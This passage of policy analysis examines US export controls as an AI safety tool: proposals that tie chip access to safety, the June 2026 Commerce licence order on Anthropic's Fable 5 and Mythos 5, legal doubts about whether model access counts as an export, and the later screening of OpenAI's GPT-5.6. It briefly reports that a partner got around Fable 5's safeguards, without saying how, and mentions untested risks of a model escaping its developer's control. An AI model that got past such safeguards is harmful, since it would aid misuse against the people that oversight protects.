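### Proposals to tie chips to safety

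Several researchers have suggested using access to computing power to make developers follow safety rules. The mildest version works through data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report high-risk cases to the government. Officials could then restrict one customer instead of a whole country. SB 1047 would have put similar duties on the operators of large clusters in California.

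Other proposals work through governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international body that would certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards. Members could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggested a club of countries that would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

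Attaching safety conditions to export licences would give regulators leverage over developers. A licence comes before training, when a developer can still change its plans, and the need for new chips every few years gives the developer a lasting reason to keep its promises. Export law also reaches companies that state fines do not. For example, BIS could license the Malaysian data centre on condition that its Chinese tenant let outside experts test the model before release. BIS already sets detailed licence conditions, such as requiring H200 buyers to screen their own customers and describe their physical security.

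But the United States would be asking foreigners to do something that federal law does not require of Americans. The French company could fairly object if it needed an American safety certificate while its competitor in Texas did not. O'Keefe's plan avoids this by requiring members to regulate their own developers first, so the United States could not currently meet the condition for membership. A national law like the FRONTIER Act would largely remove the problem.

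Enforcement is also difficult once the chips have arrived. If a buyer in Shanghai broke its promise to test a model, BIS could refuse future licences but could not take back the chips. Conditions are easier to enforce on rented chips, because the data centre can cut off a customer who violates them, but it has to know what the customer is doing. Hardware that verifies the size of a training run might eventually help it find out, but could not show whether the finished model would help someone make a weapon. BIS would need experts to judge the tests, and CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, would be the obvious source.

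Some of the objections are political. Safety conditions would give the US government more power over which foreign companies may build advanced AI, and those companies would worry about handing their test results to a competitor's government. The US government has also treated chip access as a reward for other kinds of help, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, so it might waive a safety condition for a friendly country that offered enough investment. Opponents of chip sales to China worry that a safety certificate would become an argument for selling. Stricter conditions would also give buyers another reason to choose Huawei once it has enough chips to export.

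Rented chips in third countries are probably the best place to start. BIS already reviews large rentals to Chinese companies case by case, the operator can stop the service, and many of the customers have few equally good alternatives. BIS could ask for the same framework, test summaries and incident reports that SB 53 requires, so that a Chinese developer in Malaysia would face duties similar to those of an American one in California. However, BIS would have to set the threshold below 10²⁶ operations, because the largest known Chinese training runs use far fewer.

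## The June 2026 licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either of two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called this the first export control to target specific AI models. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised to work with the government on future releases. The department's legal power to restrict ordinary users' access remains doubtful, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers when someone abroad uses it.

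### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

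Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

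At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the letter. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

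Under the EAR, a US citizen or lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person. The letter therefore affected users as follows:

| User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German engineer in Berlin | Yes |
| An American working in Paris | Yes, because the letter covered every foreign destination |
| An Indian student on a visa in Boston | Yes, as a deemed export |
| An Anthropic researcher in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes, as a deemed export |
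| A Brazilian permanent resident in Boston | No |
| An American in Ohio | No |

All six lost access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". ECRA's basic maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation, so serving 1,000 foreign users by mistake could have cost Anthropic $300 million if BIS had counted each user as a separate violation.

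On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the weakness, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. He said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety, so the government used export controls as a last resort. He thought the weakness serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official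 blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the examples it had seen exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a general way around them. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

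Nearly all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The company later reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick had no power to withdraw. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the change. If Anthropic's account is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied foreign hackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests covered only the examples in one report, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of the same weakness. The tests also have no bearing on the complaint that Anthropic reacted badly to a warning. The government has published no findings that would let outsiders judge.

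Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling the company out. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, which somewhat weakens that theory, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

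### How Anthropic regained permission

Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the first letter might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

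Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 under the full restriction. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could approve each organisation that received it. They could not do that for Fable 5, a public product with hundreds of millions of potential users, so its return depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones, and said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to an older model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available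 again worldwide on 1 July.

A letter that Reuters saw set out what Anthropic had agreed to do. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three undertakings:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. It did not promise to wait for the government's permission before releasing models.

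### The powers Lutnick cited

The first letter was a private "is informed" letter from BIS. Just Security analysed the order while the letter was still secret and called its breadth unprecedented. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can use that section to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such an agency or support its work.

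The section concerns the intelligence agencies of a few governments, but the letter also covered ordinary users elsewhere, such as a dentist in Denmark. The essay calls the choice odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could reply that a Chinese agency could open an account through a Danish company, much as smugglers have bought chips through front companies. Evasion is a fair concern, but this argument would justify a worldwide licence for almost anything an intelligence agency could buy through a middleman, and even BIS's chip rules treat Denmark differently from China.

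Lutnick also cited a part of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817, that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The statute allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress foresaw individual letters. But it also provides for an interagency process to identify the technologies, with public comment.

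On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had followed that process, what evidence showed a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

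Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law didn't require it to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments that review licence applications do not have to approve "is informed" letters. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled such assessments and named CAISI.

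His answer fits BIS's ordinary use of these letters, but it does not settle the question about emerging technologies. If the government relied on its power over those technologies, it still had to show that someone had properly identified the two models as such a technology. It could avoid this problem by relying on section 744.22 alone, but its case would then depend entirely on the military intelligence risk, for which Lutnick's letter gave no facts.

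### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both powers cover exports, reexports and transfers. When a user in Berlin sends Fable 5 a question, the model computes the answer on a server, and the user receives the answer but never the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

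Rozenshtein considers whether the government could be controlling the weights, the model's answers or any use of the model. The government's case is clearest for the weights. Sending them abroad would be an export of the technology itself, and giving them to a foreign engineer in California would be a deemed export. But controlling the weights would affect only a small number of Anthropic's employees and no ordinary users.

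The models' answers are a more promising basis for restricting users. The EAR define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item. An answer explaining how to build controlled hacking software might meet that definition, and sending it to Berlin would then be an export. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. Most answers, such as a menu translation for a tourist, contain no controlled technology. This argument could support a duty to block certain answers, but hardly a ban on all of them.

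To justify the whole order, the government probably has to argue that any use of the model releases the technology behind it. The main obstacle to that argument is BIS's own past positions. Since 2009, BIS has treated computing over a network as a service outside the EAR. In a 2016 rule, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance of access. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or code.

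The government's best reply is that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay compares those answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code. The comparison is useful but inexact, because distillation may give a competitor much of what it wants without the original weights. Still, distillation takes a very large number of answers, so a limit on suspicious bulk use would address it far better than a ban on all use by foreign users.

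The House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January also counts against the government. Rozenshtein takes it as a sign that export controls didn't already cover remote use. This is only moderate evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. But even in its November rule, BIS did not treat renting a chip as an export in itself.

The government's broad reading creates another difficulty for its case against Fable 5. Software that a company has made widely available to the public is generally outside the EAR, which, according to the essay, gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The defence is weak if the controlled item is the weights, which Anthropic never published. But if using Fable 5 amounts to receiving its technology, Anthropic had already offered that technology to the public for three days. The government would have to explain why offering it was a release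 but not a publication. This difficulty does not arise for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

Other statutes provide no better basis for the requirement. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind those powers exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The sanctions rules have no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The government also could not rely on the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights.

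One customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which would normally leave a judge little to decide unless Legion could show that the government was likely to impose similar controls again. ECRA's limits on lawsuits against BIS were another obstacle.

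On these arguments, the department could probably restrict foreign employees' access to the weights but not most users' access to the running model. The legal uncertainty still favoured the department, because Anthropic could either comply at once and negotiate, or keep serving foreigners and risk criminal charges while a court decided.

### A safety measure in the form of an export control

Unlike the chip controls, the licence requirement was in substance an AI safety intervention. The government restricted a model because it thought people could misuse it, and the company regained permission partly by changing the model's safeguards, a change that CAISI tested. The company's undertakings on finding risks and reporting malicious activity resemble duties in a safety statute, and it also promised to cooperate on future models, beyond the two in the letter.

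The intervention addressed only the government's concern that hackers or foreign intelligence services would misuse the models. The reported undertakings did not specifically require Anthropic to test whether a model might escape the company's control.

The nationality rule was also a poor fit for that concern. An American criminal in the United States could do as much damage with Fable 5 as a foreign one, but the letter did not require a licence to serve him. He lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. If it had been able to verify nationality instantly, it could have obeyed the letter while leaving the weakness available to every American in the country. The new classifier, by contrast, applied to users of every nationality.

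California's SB 53 shows what the export control lacked and what it could do that the state cannot:

| | Letter of 12 June | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Private, with immediate effect | Public, about three months between signature and taking effect |
| Standards | No published test for a model's safeguards | Published duties, but no limit on acceptable risk |
| Evidence | No technical findings in the letter | Developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
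| Means of challenge | Licence application, with limited access to the courts | Defence in court if the state seeks a penalty |
| Users in the United States | Foreign nationals only | Duties do not depend on users' nationality |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in effect | No |

SB 53 is fairer to developers and much easier for the public to follow. But if Sacks was right about the danger, a fine of up to $1 million months later would have been a poor remedy. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is closer to what was needed, because a statute defines it. Anthropic said it supported such a power in principle, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that third-party assessment should come first and that the law should protect developers from political favouritism.

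Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June order was blunt because there was no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and choose a proportionate response. A proportionate response might have been to give Anthropic a few days to improve the classifier, with a suspension if it missed the deadline. Sacks says officials first asked the company to fix the problem, while Anthropic says they never gave it written details. A statute with a fixed procedure would have produced a record showing whose account was right.

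Axios reported that withdrawing the models also caused uncertainty among allies who had lost a tool for their cyber defence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Opponents of chip controls similarly argue that the controls push buyers to Huawei.

### Government screening of later models

The government soon restricted another company's model without using export law. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer",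 and the first group was to have 20 partners.

OpenAI presented this as a temporary step until the government finished the framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability. Altman said publicly that the process was not quite optimal. The limits ended in early July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the administration had given a "green light", saying that OpenAI needed no permission.

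OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what had happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order had stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for new models, but the threat of an export control gave developers a strong reason to act as if one existed.

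Members of both parties were uneasy about this way of making policy. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, criticised ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major decisions through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

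The framework did not become a public rule. The order had told the National Security Agency's director to decide which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyberattack abilities. Such a test measures danger more directly than the amount of training computation does, but a developer cannot work out the result in advance. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and smaller companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

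There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could tune a model to pass published tests and an attacker could learn what they miss. It is harder to justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how a company can contest the result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalised the framework in August but had not released it. By mid-October it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Unresolved questions included which models it covered and whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments.

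Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported in August that the plan would also exempt open models. This spares small developers a review and keeps American open models competitive with Chinese ones. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not an open one that people have already downloaded. The best open models are only months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills, so screening only closed models would mainly give defenders those months to prepare.

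BIS's November rule on remote access does not cover the use of American models from abroad, so screening new models still depends on an unpublished framework and companies' cooperation. If a developer refused to cooperate, the government's quickest option would be to send another private letter, which would raise the same doubt about whether using a model is an export.
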